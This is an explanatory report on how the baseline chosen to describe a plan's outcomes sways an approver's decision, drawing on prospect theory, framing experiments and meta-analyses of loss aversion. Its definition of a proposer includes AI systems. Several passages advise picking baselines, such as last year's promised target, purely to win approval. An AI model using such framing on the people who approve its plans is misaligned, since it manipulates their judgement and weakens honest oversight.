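# How the Choice of Baseline Changes the Approval of a Plan

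## What a baseline is and how it turns an outcome into a gain or a loss

A baseline is the situation against which someone measures a plan's results. A health ministry that credits a vaccination programme with saving 200 lives compares the programme with a world in which those 200 people died. A company that reports a cost overrun compares its spending with a budget it wrote earlier. Some such comparison is hard to avoid, because nobody can tell whether a programme is any good from the result alone, for example that "after the programme, 9,800 people in the district will be alive".

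Psychologists and economists have studied how the choice of comparison affects decisions since the 1970s, mostly under the name of reference dependence. Much of the work goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as changes from some neutral level and think much less about the outcomes themselves. If that is right, moving the neutral level can change which option people choose even when the options stay the same. This matters wherever one party writes a plan and another must approve or reject it, because whoever writes the plan usually picks the comparison too.

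The proposer is the person, organisation or AI system that puts forward a plan and describes its outcomes. The approver accepts or rejects the plan. An end state is the situation that results from a choice, described without comparison to anything else.

The example used throughout is a plan that an approver can accept or reject. Rejecting it leaves 40 units of something valuable for certain. Accepting it leaves either 100 units or none. The chance of getting the 100 matters for whether the plan is a good idea, but the definitions don't depend on it.

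The effect reported in a proposal is the outcome minus the baseline. Measured from 0, the plan brings a gain of 100 or no change, and rejection brings a gain of 40. Measured from 40, the plan brings a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, and rejection changes nothing. Measured from 100, the plan brings no change or a loss of 100, and rejection brings a certain loss of 60. The end states are the same in all three descriptions, but the 40 units left after rejection count as a gain, no change or a loss depending on the baseline.

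Describing a plan's end state, instead of its gain or loss from a baseline, still requires someone to decide what to count. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, say that business schools used to advise students to "think about total assets", but they find this advice easier to give than to follow. With a public health policy, for instance, it isn't clear whether the end state to look at is overall mortality, mortality from all diseases, or deaths from the one disease that the policy addresses.

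### Misinforming an approver and swaying one

Subtracting the same number from every outcome does not change the differences between them. In the example, success is 60 units better than rejection whichever baseline the proposer uses. This raises the question of why the baseline should matter, which has two quite different answers.

An approver who doesn't know the end states has to work them out from the proposal. Suppose the proposer writes that rejection would leave 10 units, when it would really leave 40. Success then looks 90 units better than rejection, and failure only 10 units worse. The approver has a false belief about the world, which someone can correct by checking the forecast. A true baseline can cause a similar error if the proposer doesn't state it. An approver who reads "a gain of 100" and adds it to the 40 that rejection would leave will expect 140. Similarly, if the proposer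 measures the plan from 0 and rejection from 100, a gain of 100 stands next to a loss of 60, and the plan seems to be ahead by 160.

The other answer concerns an approver who already knows all the numbers. The proposer can tell this approver that rejection secures 40 units that might otherwise not exist, or that rejection gives up 60 of the 100 units within reach. Both statements are true, and the approver learns nothing new from either. They can still differ in felt value, meaning how good or bad the difference from the baseline seems to the approver. Felt value depends on the approver's reference point, the level the approver actually uses to sort outcomes into gains and losses, which may differ from the baseline in the proposal.

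Fact-checking can correct a false baseline but does very little about one that is true but selected. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, give an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Legislators were debating whether shops could pass the cost of processing credit cards on to customers, so that card users would pay more than cash users. Representatives of the card industry asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The two prices would be the same under either name. "Discount" makes the higher price the normal one, so a customer who pays by card forgoes a gain. "Surcharge" makes the lower price normal, so the same customer takes a loss. Tversky and Kahneman expect customers to mind the surcharge more, though they offer no figures for this case. Still, the industry evidently thought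 this accurate label was worth asking for.

### The value function

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, has a formula for felt value. Write x for an end state and R for the reference point:

- v(x) = (x − R)^a, if x is at or above R
- v(x) = −L(R − x)^a, if x is below R

The exponent a sets how quickly the response to a change flattens out, and the factor L sets how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated both from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums of money. They wrote the formula in terms of changes from zero, which is equivalent, and allowed gains and losses to have different exponents. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses,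 and the median loss factor was 2.25.

A value of L above 1 means that people are loss averse, giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. With these estimates, a loss of $10 feels about as bad as a gain of $25 feels good. The students' raw answers also show loss aversion. When asked how large a win would make up for an even chance of losing $25, the median student wanted $61. The median answer was $101 for a possible loss of $50, $202 for $100, and $280 for $150, so the wins were roughly twice the losses.

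When a is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less the farther it lies from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The step from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. The same goes for losses, so somebody who already expects a big loss is not much deterred by a somewhat bigger one and may gamble to get back to zero.

*Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026), a theoretical paper on the shape of such functions, distinguishes loss aversion, a comparison between the two sides of the reference point, from diminishing sensitivity, the curve within each side. In the formula above, either can exist without the other. Setting a to 1 and L to 2 gives only loss aversion, with two straight lines that meet at a kink. Setting a to 0.88 and L to 1 gives only diminishing sensitivity, with two matching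 curves and no extra weight on losses.

The 1992 estimates give the following felt values for the running example. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Reference point | End state 100 | End state 40 | End state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gain of 100, felt as +57.5 | gain of 40, felt as +25.7 | no change, 0 |
| 40 | gain of 60, felt as +36.7 | no change, 0 | loss of 40, felt as −57.8 |
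| 100 | no change, 0 | loss of 60, felt as −82.6 | loss of 100, felt as −129.5 |

In each row, success is 60 plain units better than rejection, and failure is 40 units worse. In felt value, those distances are about 32 and 26 for an approver who measures from 0, about 37 and 58 for one who measures from 40, and about 83 and 47 for one who measures from 100. This solves the puzzle about subtraction. If felt value were a straight line, every row would keep the proportion of 60 to 40, and the baseline would make no difference to a fully informed approver. But the line bends, most sharply at the reference point, so moving that point lengthens some distances and shortens others. A proposer who wants approval therefore has a reason to care which baseline the approver uses.

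The numbers are medians from a couple of dozen students choosing between sums of money, and the students differed. *Reference Point Effects* (Dean, 2022), a set of lecture slides for an economics course, cites a study by Chapman and colleagues in which half of a representative sample of Americans were loss tolerant. Chapman and colleagues suspect that earlier work relied too heavily on students. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a particular committee has a loss factor of 2.25, or even one above 1. The formula also leaves out the other half of prospect theory, the decision weights that stand in for probabilities. People tend to treat moderate and high probabilities as smaller than they are, and small ones as larger.

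### The same end states and different choices

The best evidence that reference points matter comes from experiments that keep the end states fixed. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups one hypothetical problem each (Problems 11 and 12). People in the first group imagined that they had just received 1,000 on top of what they owned, then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Of the 70 people in this group, 84% took the certain 500. People in the second group imagined that they had received 2,000, then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Of these 68 people, 69% took the gamble.

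Once the bonus is included, the two problems offer the same outcomes. The sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer, with even chances. Anyone who cared only about end states would therefore make the same choice in both problems. To explain why people chose differently, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that they set the bonus aside, since it was common to both options, and judged the remaining amounts relative to what they had after receiving it.

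The value function gives the same pattern. A sure gain of 500 has a felt value of about 237, while half the felt value of 1,000 is about 218, so the sure gain is preferred. For losses, both figures become negative and are multiplied by 2.25, so the sure option is worse. The reversal comes from diminishing sensitivity. The decision weights contribute somewhat, since they also count against the gamble for gains and in its favour for losses. Loss aversion plays no part, because the factor of 2.25 applies equally to both options.

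Loss aversion shows up when a gamble has outcomes on both sides of the reference point. Dean describes an experiment of this kind, with payoffs in Israeli agoras. One group received 3,500 and chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of gaining 1,500 or losing 500. The other group received nothing up front and chose between a sure 4,000 and an even chance of 5,000 or 3,000. The end states are again the same for both groups. In the first group, 38% chose the gamble, compared with 54% in the second, where no outcome was a loss. With the 1992 estimates, the second group's options are almost tied, at 1,478 for the sure amount and 1,474 for the gamble, which fits the nearly even split. For the first group, the formula gives 237 for the sure amount and only 45 for the gamble, yet more than a third of people gambled. The median formula gets the direction of the effect right but makes it look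 more uniform than it was. Perhaps many of these people were not especially loss averse, or perhaps some of them added the 3,500 to each outcome and compared the totals.

Both of these experiments changed something about the imagined or actual starting position, but the much better known disease problem of 1981 changed only the wording. Tversky and Kahneman told students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. For 152 of the students, one programme would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure programme and 28% chose the gamble. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under one programme, and that the other had a one-third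 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble and 22% chose the sure programme.

Under both sure programmes, 200 people live and 400 die. The descriptions differ in their baseline, as Kahneman and Tversky explained three years later. Describing 200 people as "saved" compares the outcome with a world in which the disease kills all 600, so the programme is a gain of 200 lives. Saying that 400 "will die" compares it with a world in which the disease kills nobody, so the same programme is a loss of 400 lives.

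The formula matches both majority choices if we apply an exponent estimated from gambles over dollars to human lives, which is a stretch and only an illustration. Saving 200 people for certain has a value of 106, against 93 for the gamble, and 400 certain deaths have a value of −439, against −418 for the gamble. These margins look small next to majorities of more than 70%, but decision weights widen the second one considerably. On the 1992 estimates, people treat a two-thirds chance of a loss as if it were about 0.56, which raises the gamble's value from −418 to −353. The weights barely change the one-third chance of a gain. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's observation that the preference for risk in the "die" version was stronger than the aversion to it in the "saved" version.

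The students' reversal was probably not just carelessness. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and it persisted when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. Respondents were typically puzzled when shown the conflict. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure option in one version, the gamble in the other, and consistency between the two. Decision theorists call this kind of consistency invariance, the principle that two descriptions a person recognises as equivalent should lead to the same choice. The experiment did not record anyone's reference point. The claim that people took it from the wording is an inference from their choices and needs separate evidence.

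### Three places to take a baseline from

The disease problem contains two of the baselines that proposers use most. The first, "all 600 die", is a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what would happen without the plan. The second, "nobody dies", is the current situation, since the outbreak has not begun. A minister could use the first to present the sure programme as 200 rescues, a critic could use the second to present it as 400 deaths, and both would be telling the truth.

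Proposers also use an earlier result, or a target that someone set in the past, as a baseline. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a bettor who has lost $140 at the races that afternoon and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If the baseline is the money the bettor has now, the bet is a chance to win $140 at the risk of losing $10. If the baseline is the money the bettor had that morning, it is a chance to break even at the risk of being down $150 instead of $140. The second baseline makes the bet more tempting, because the extra $10 loss falls on the flat part of the curve. Tversky and Kahneman cite a finding that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. This fits their account, although bettors might have other reasons for choosing long shots then.

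In the running example, all three baselines can be available at once. Suppose the units are homes and nobody has built any yet, so the current situation is 0. If the approver rejects the plan, a modest scheme will build 40 homes, so the counterfactual baseline is 40. If the proposer promised 100 homes last year, the target is 100. Each figure is correct and corresponds to a row of the table above.

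Approvers also bring their own reference points. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the reference point is usually a state a person has adapted to, that social norms and expectations sometimes set it, and that it can also be an aspiration, realistic or not. *Reference dependence*, an online chapter on behavioural economics, gives the example of a 5% pay rise that feels like a loss to someone who expected 10%. The chapter also repeats a problem from a 1999 paper by Heath and colleagues about two people who usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish sets a goal of 39. Both stop, exhausted, at 35, which is ten more than usual, but only Sally is pleased, because she met her goal.

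## Which baseline makes a plan most attractive

Suppose the plan in the housing example has a 40% chance of producing its 100 homes. Its average result is then 40 homes, the same number that rejection secures for certain, so an approver who cared only about averages would have no preference. Assume for now that the approver takes the proposer's baseline as a reference point and multiplies each felt value by its plain probability. Any preference then comes from the curve of felt value. The figures that follow are this report's own illustrative calculations from the 1992 estimates, not experimental results.

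With a baseline of 0, success is worth 57.5 and failure 0, so the plan is worth 0.4 × 57.5 = 23.0. Rejection is worth 25.7, so the approver rejects the plan. With a baseline of 40, the plan has a 0.4 chance of +36.7 and a 0.6 chance of −57.8, which comes to −20.0. Rejection is worth 0, so the approver rejects the plan again, by a much wider margin. With a baseline of 100, the plan has a 0.6 chance of −129.5, which comes to −77.7, while rejection is a certain −82.6, so the approver accepts the plan.

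| Baseline | Plan | Rejection | Choice | Lowest chance of success the approver would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | reject | 45% |
| 40 | −20.0 | 0 | reject | 61% |
| 100 | −77.7 | −82.6 | accept | 36% |

In the housing example, the proposer promised 100 homes last year. The proposer should therefore present the plan as the only remaining way to keep that promise. If the proposer compares the plan with the current situation (0) or with what would happen without it (40), the approver turns it down.

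With a baseline of 100 homes, the reversal in favor of the plan comes entirely from diminishing sensitivity, not from loss aversion. Every outcome is a loss or no change, so the loss factor L multiplies both options equally. The plan is worth −L × 0.6 × 100^0.88 and rejection is worth −L × 60^0.88. Dividing both by L leaves a loss of 34.5 for the plan and 36.7 for rejection, so the plan is the better option whether L is 1, 2.25 or 10. Falling short by 100 homes is 67% worse than falling short by 60 if we count homes, but it feels only 57% worse, so the approver would rather risk the bigger shortfall than accept the smaller one for certain. If felt value were proportional to the number of homes, both losses would be 60 and the approver would be indifferent.

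Loss aversion explains most of the plan's negative value from a baseline of 40, where the plan mixes a possible gain with a possible loss. With L set to 1, the plan would be worth −0.7 instead of −20.0.

The approver starts to accept the plan at a baseline of about 82, so the proposer doesn't have to reach 100 exactly. Baselines above 100 also work, but less well the higher they are, because both shortfalls lie on a flatter and straighter part of the curve. At a baseline of 200, the plan needs a 39% chance of success, just below the 40% that someone who cared only about averages would require.

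Adding the decision weights that this calculation leaves out would not change any of the three choices. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) gives the standard formula for these weights with its 1992 parameters. A 40% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.37, and a 60% chance of a loss gets about 0.52. The plan is then worth 21.3 from a baseline of 0, −16.4 from 40 and −67.1 from 100, while the values for rejection stay the same. The approver still accepts only from 100, and by a larger margin than without the weights.

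The last column of the table better shows how much the baseline matters, since few real plans are exactly fair bets. With a baseline of 100 homes, the approver would accept a plan with a 37% chance of success, which produces 37 homes on average, 3 fewer than the 40 that rejection would produce. With a baseline of 40, the approver would turn down a plan with a 60% chance of success, which produces 60 homes on average, 20 more than rejection would. On these estimates, a baseline can do more harm by leading the approver to reject a good gamble than by leading them to accept a bad one.

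### A plan without risk

Now take a plan that leads to 60 homes for certain, with 40 homes if the approver rejects it. Probabilities no longer matter, and the 1992 estimates give these values:

| Baseline | Plan judged alone | Rejection | Plan's advantage over rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 25.7 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 |
| 60 | 0 | −31.4 | 31.4 |
| 100 | −57.8 | −82.6 | 24.8 |

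Someone who judges the plan without comparing it to rejection likes it best when the baseline is low. This is true of any curve on which more is better, because lowering the baseline makes every outcome a bigger gain or a smaller loss.

An approver who compares the plan with rejection prefers it at every baseline, because 60 homes are better than 40, but the baseline changes how strongly. That strength matters when there are objections unrelated to the number of homes, such as the plan's price or a year of roadworks. If those objections weigh 20 on the same scale as the preference, the plan passes with a baseline of 60 or 100 but fails with a baseline of 0 or 40. The plan is most attractive when the baseline is close to its own result, because rejection then becomes a loss of 20 homes on the steepest part of the curve.

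So the proposer needs to know how the approver will judge the plan before choosing a baseline. If a funder asks only for the expected benefits, the proposer should measure from 0 and report 60 new homes. If the funder also asks what would happen after a refusal, the proposer should treat the 60 homes as settled and report that a refusal would mean losing 20 of them. The baseline of 0 gives the plan its highest value when judged alone but, of the four baselines in the table, it gives the smallest advantage over rejection.

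### An expert who discloses everything

*Strategic framing to influence clients' risky decisions* (De Jaegher, 2019) presents a general model of a proposer who can choose only the baseline, or reference point. The proposer is an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or mechanic, who always wants the client to buy the expert's services. The client is the approver and decides whether to buy. The expert tells the client which actions are available, what each can lead to and how likely each outcome is, whereas economists usually assume that the expert knows more than the client and can exploit the difference. The expert then sets the client's baseline. The client works out the felt value of each action from that baseline and chooses the action with the higher value, without ever considering that a different baseline might have led to a different choice.

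Of the two actions, the safe one always leads to a middling outcome (M), and the risky one leads to either a high outcome (H) or a bad one (B). The expert may be selling either action. A treatment that might not work is a risky service. A patient who declines it stays ill but saves the money (M), while a patient who buys it either recovers (H) or stays ill and has also paid (B). Preventive care is a safe service. A patient who buys it pays a known cost and stays well (M), while a patient who declines it either stays well without paying (H) or falls ill (B).

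De Jaegher sums up the client's attitude in one ratio. Write f for the felt value of an outcome from the chosen reference point:

- risk tolerance = [f(H) − f(M)] / [f(M) − f(B)]

The top of the ratio is what the client stands to win by taking the risk, and the bottom is what the client stands to lose. The client takes the risky action if the ratio is at least as large as the odds of failure, which are the chance of B divided by the chance of H. In the housing example, the odds of failure are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The ratio is 1.24 from a baseline of 0, 0.64 from 40 and 1.76 from 100. As before, the approver takes the risk only from a baseline of 100.

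When the expert knows a single client's odds, a range of reference points will lead that client to buy. To narrow the range, De Jaegher assumes that clients differ in ways the expert cannot see. A doctor might report a treatment's general success rate, which each patient privately adjusts for their own habits. The expert then maximises the chance of a sale by choosing the reference point that makes clients as tolerant of risk as possible when the service is risky, and as averse to it as possible when the service is safe. A proposer facing a committee is in a similar position if the members privately disagree about the chance of success.

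The baseline that makes a risky plan most attractive always lies above M. It is at H if the client is strongly loss averse and otherwise usually a little below H, so the client sees nearly every outcome as a loss. The one exception is a curve on which the willingness to gamble stays the same however far the outcomes lie below the baseline, in which case any baseline at or above H works equally well. In the housing example, the best baseline for the risky plan is less than a tenth of a home below 100.

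For a safe service, the best reference point is at or below M, the result of buying the service. If the client is loss averse enough, it is exactly M. The client then counts M as already theirs, so turning the service down means gambling with it, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. If the client is less loss averse, the best point is between B and M. Suppose the proposer in the housing example is selling the certain 40 homes and wants the approver to turn down the gamble. The best baseline is about 38, and 40 does almost as well. The gamble would need a 61% chance of success for the approver to prefer it, compared with 45% with a baseline of 0.

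Whether this harms the client depends on what is good for the client, which may differ from what the client chooses. De Jaegher assumes that people are ordinarily risk averse in how they experience outcomes, regardless of how the wording affected their decision. If the risky action is no better on average than the safe one, the expert's power to frame harms the client only when the expert is selling the risky action. If the risky action is better on average and likely enough to succeed that even a cautious person should take it, the harm comes from an expert who is selling the safe action. Complete disclosure doesn't protect the client in either case, because the client in the model already has all the facts.

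The most questionable assumption is that the expert can choose any reference point. De Jaegher concedes that clients may consider only reference points that fit their expectations, and that the effect could wear off once they have time to think or to talk to family and friends, who may see the decision differently. His defence is that people buy such services rarely and sometimes have to decide at once, as when a dentist recommends a root canal. That seems fair for a dental patient, but less so for a planning committee that meets every month with opponents of the scheme present.

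Even within the model, when there are several treatments of increasing risk, the expert's framing may get the client to choose the safest or the riskiest, but not one in between. A risk-averse client chooses the safest, a risk-loving client chooses the riskiest, and a risk-neutral client might not care which they get.

The results are theorems about a hypothetical client. De Jaegher does not test them experimentally, but he suggests an experiment in which some participants play experts and others play clients. He regards his model as one extreme, with fully rational clients at the other, and says that only data can show where real clients fall between them.

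### Getting an approver to accept a sure cost

Some plans require the approver to give something up, such as a plan that would reduce the number of homes from 60 to 40 to make room for a flood barrier. The figures for the riskless plan then apply in reverse. The sacrifice feels like 31.4 if the approver measures from the present 60 homes, 24.8 from 100, and 11.0 from 0. The present is therefore about the worst baseline for this proposer, and moving the baseline far enough in either direction makes the sacrifice feel smaller.

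Schwartz, Goldberg and Hazen (2008), in *Prospect theory, reference points, and health decisions*, proved a general version of this for medical screening. People may avoid a colonoscopy because the unpleasantness of the test puts them off more than the chance of catching cancer early attracts them. The test lowers well-being by an amount C. For someone who measures from their present health, this feels like a loss of C that starts at the reference point, where the value curve is steepest. If the reference point is higher than present health by D, the person already feels a loss of D, and the test deepens it to C + D. Because of diminishing sensitivity, that further loss feels no worse than going from 0 to C. If the reference point is lower than present health by more than C, the test only reduces a gain, which hurts less than an equal loss if people are loss averse.

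Schwartz and colleagues suggest how a patient might adopt either reference point. Patients who think about the decline that comes with age can end up comparing their future health with the better health they have now, while those who think about past hardship can end up comparing the test with something worse. In focus groups about prostate cancer, one man who said he would have surgery despite the side effects brought up the three and a half years he had spent with a partially paralysed hand. Such remarks show that people sometimes reason this way, but not that a doctor could get more patients tested by prompting them to. They leave that question to future experiments.

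The reference point may also affect how the patient feels about the possible benefits, and the direction in which it moves matters. Suppose the patient's health is at 60, the test would lower it by 20, and early treatment would raise it to 100. On the 1992 estimates, moving the reference point from 60 to 80 reduces the felt loss from the test from 31.4 to 26.4 and raises the felt benefit of treatment from 25.7 to 45.4, and both changes favour the test. Schwartz and colleagues show that raising the reference point favours the test whatever the chance of benefit, as long as the reference point is no higher than the health that treatment would bring.

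Moving the reference point down to 20 cuts the felt cost much further, to 11.7, but also lowers the felt benefit to 21.6. This makes the plan more attractive here, but it could make it less attractive if the test were only a minor nuisance and very likely to help. Low reference points also help less with rare harms. Schwartz and colleagues cite perforation rates of 0.2–0.4% for purely diagnostic colonoscopies, and few people have experienced anything worse than a perforated bowel. They therefore think drawing attention to future decline is more promising.

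De Jaegher compares his results with theirs and finds that risk changes the best baseline for one kind of proposer. If both outcomes are certain and the proposer favours the worse one, the best baseline is as low as possible, because differences between large gains feel small. If the alternative is a gamble, a proposer who favours the safe option does better to raise the baseline towards that option's result. With a very low baseline, the gamble's bad outcome looks like a smaller gain rather than a loss, so the approver's loss aversion doesn't count against the gamble.

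A common prediction, made by Rothman, Salovey and others, is that health messages about losses promote procedures that seem risky and messages about gains promote those that seem safe. Schwartz and colleagues, who describe this work, report that public health studies have generally supported the prediction, with at least one failure. De Jaegher's model gives the same result for risky procedures, but for safe ones it favours a mixed message if people are loss averse enough. This message would treat paying for prevention and staying well as normal, illness as a loss, and the money saved by skipping prevention as a gain.

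### How strong loss aversion is

Several of these results depend on a loss factor of 2.25, which was estimated from 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) statistically combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. It put the mean loss factor at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The original 2.25 is outside that range, and so is 1, which would mean no loss aversion.

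*Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier working paper on the same data, shows how much the estimates differ. The median was 1.69, below the mean because some studies reported very large values. About 94% of the estimates were above 1. Estimates tended to be higher in field experiments than in laboratory experiments, and higher in samples from the general population than in students. But the recorded features of the studies explained only about 14% of the variation between estimates, so they would be little help in predicting a particular approver's loss factor. Money was the reward in 154 of the 185 studies and health in two, so the data give little support for applying the average to a hospital board.

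Researchers may also be more likely to publish results that show loss aversion. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, or roughly 1.7, but the difference could be due to chance. Imprecise estimates were often large and rarely small, which can be a sign of selective publication. Brown and colleagues point out that this test works poorly for loss factors, which cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. They find no bias large enough to overturn their general result.

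The working paper describes two earlier meta-analyses with lower estimates. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) looked at consumers' choices between brands and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. Walasek and colleagues (2018) fitted a single model to the raw data from 17 articles on gambles that mix gains and losses, and got 1.31. Their sample of 19 estimates was much smaller, but using one model removes some of the variation that arises when teams analyse their data differently. A typical value from about 1.3 to 2 would fit all this evidence reasonably well.

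Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Gal's doubts go back to an experiment he ran as a graduate student in 2003. He repeated a classic study in which people who own a mug value it more than people who don't. Psychologists usually explain this result by saying that owners hate to lose their mugs. Gal got the same result, but his participants didn't seem to care much about the mugs either way. He began to suspect that they simply hadn't bothered to trade.

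This is a good objection to the mug studies, but Brown and colleagues' average does not rest on them. They left out studies that only compared buying and selling prices, because the researchers had not set out to estimate a loss factor. The objection that loss aversion varies with the setting is harder to answer. Undark quotes the behavioural scientists Ert and Erev, who wrote in 2013 that losses seem to loom larger "in some settings, but not in others". Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) also mention studies in which loss aversion disappeared or reversed when the context of the choice changed. An average near 2 can include settings in which the factor is 1 or less.

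### Which baselines still work if loss aversion is weak

The table shows how much the loss factor changes the lowest chance of success at which the approver would accept the plan in the risky housing example.

| Loss factor | Baseline 0 | Baseline 40 | Baseline 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| 1.955 | 45% | 58% | 36% |
| 1.31 | 45% | 48% | 36% |
| 1 | 45% | 41% | 36% |

The columns for 0 and 100 don't change, because neither baseline puts a gain and a loss into the same choice. So a proposer with a risky plan can still win approval by measuring from the best outcome, even if Gal and Rucker are entirely right. For the same reason, as Brown and colleagues note, researchers can't use choices between pure losses to measure loss aversion.

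Weak loss aversion removes most of the disadvantage of measuring a risky plan from a baseline of 40. If the approver's loss-aversion factor is below about 1.15, 0 is the worst of the three baselines for the proposer. An approver with a factor below about 0.95 would accept even the original plan, which has a 40% chance of success, from a baseline of 40. Such approvers may not be rare, because Chapman and colleagues found that half of a representative American sample was loss tolerant.

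A proposer who wants the safe option approved has the most to lose here. If the factor is 1, the best baseline for keeping the approver away from the gamble drops from about 38 to about 12, and the gamble then needs a 46% chance of success for the approver to choose it. A baseline of 0 would require 45%, so choosing the baseline carefully gains this proposer almost nothing.

For the riskless plan, a low baseline is still best if the approver judges the plan alone. If the approver compares it with rejection, lowering the factor from 2.25 to 1 reduces the plan's advantage at a baseline of 60 from 31.4 to 14.0, the same as at a baseline of 40. The best baseline is then 50, halfway between the two results, but the advantage there is only 15.2. Schwartz and colleagues' advice about sure costs still holds, but the effect is smaller. Moving the baseline from 60 to 0 reduces the felt cost of giving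 up 20 homes from 14.0 to 11.0, compared with a drop from 31.4 to 11.0 when the factor is 2.25.

The reversal at 100 does need diminishing sensitivity for losses. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, summarises 812 estimates from 166 papers and finds that the average pattern fits diminishing sensitivity. However, the curve may be quite shallow. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, describes the value function that researchers usually assume as close to linear, and De Jaegher notes that estimates are often straighter for losses than for gains. If the exponent is 0.95 instead of 0.88, the plan needs a 38% chance of success to be approved from a baseline of 100, only two percentage points less than an approver who goes by averages would require. An approver whose exponent for losses is above 1 minds each further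 home lost more than the last, and would reject the original plan if it were measured from 100.

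## Whether approvers adopt the baseline they are given

A proposer gains little from choosing the best baseline if the approver measures the plan against something else. De Jaegher avoids this problem by modeling an expert who can set any reference point. In practice, approvers might ignore the stated baseline and find a reference point in the options themselves. They might also take the baseline as a clue to what the proposer knows, in which case following it could be sensible.

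### Reference points that people find for themselves

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, studied which reference points people use when nobody suggests one. Their subjects were 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, with an average age of 22. Each made 70 choices between two options on a computer screen that showed every possible payoff and its probability. Subjects had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real money. Those who did earned 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary in Moldova, and two won about a full week's salary.

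Every payoff was positive, so nobody could lose money, but a payoff below someone's reference point could still feel like a loss.

Baillon and colleagues compared six rules that people might use to set a reference point. Suppose one option pays 100 or 0 with equal chance, and the other pays 75 with a 25% chance and 25 otherwise. Someone who follows the MaxMin rule compares the worst result of each option, 0 and 25, and takes the higher one as the reference point. This is 25, the most they can be sure of getting. Someone who follows the MinMax rule compares the best results, 100 and 75, and takes the lower one, 75.

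The table applies the six rules to the housing example, in which the plan has a 40% chance of producing 100 homes and rejecting it leaves 40 homes for certain. The last column gives the share of subjects who used each rule, according to the median estimates.

| Rule | Reference point | In the housing example | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | What the person has before choosing | 0 | 30% |
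| MaxMin | The best of the worst results | 40 | 30% |
| MinMax | The worst of the best results | 40 | 10% |
| Most likely outcome | The single result with the highest probability | 40 | 1% |
| Expected value | Each option's own average | 40 for both options | 6% |
| The prospect itself | Each option's own range of possible results | 40 for rejection; 100 or 0 for the plan | 20% |

A person who uses the last rule compares what they get from an option with what they could have got from the same option. If the option gives an even chance of 100 or nothing, there is a 25% chance that they get 100 and compare it with nothing, a 25% chance that they get nothing and compare it with 100, and a 50% chance that the result and the comparison are equal. Economists often use this rule to represent people who judge outcomes against their expectations.

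It's difficult to infer a rule from somebody's choices, because a cautious choice could come from a high loss factor, a sharply bending value curve or a particular reference point. Baillon and colleagues therefore put all the rules into one model with the same form of value curve, loss factor and decision weights. They estimated these quantities separately for each person while assuming that people resemble one another to some degree. This approach, Bayesian hierarchical modelling, uses everyone's answers to improve each person's estimates, and it pulls those of erratic subjects towards the group average. It also gives the probability that a person uses each rule. One subject had about a 60% chance of using the prospect itself and a 25% chance of using MinMax, while another was almost certainly using MaxMin.

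The status quo and MaxMin together described about 60% of the subjects. These two rules still best fitted 60–75% of subjects when Baillon and colleagues changed the model's assumptions about decision weights and about the value of money apart from gains and losses. The share for the prospect itself was less stable, falling from 20% to 10% when they removed decision weights from the two rules that give each option its own reference point.

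The model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the estimation. When the subjects saw the same question twice, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time, so a better rule could not have improved the predictions much.

None of the six rules sets a common reference point of 100 homes for both options, the baseline that would get the housing plan approved. On the 1992 estimates, an approver who follows any of the rules would reject the plan. A person who uses the prospect itself as the reference point would feel a 24% chance of gaining 100 and the same chance of losing 100, and the loss weighs more. The MinMax users might be an exception, because their median loss factor was only 0.50, so they counted gains twice as much as losses. With that factor, they would accept the plan from a reference point of 40.

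The MaxMin users are the hardest for this proposer to persuade. They measure from the 40 homes that rejection guarantees, so they would need a 61% chance of success to approve, compared with 45% for those who measure from the status quo. Telling them about the 100 homes promised last year would not change this if they derive their reference point from the options.

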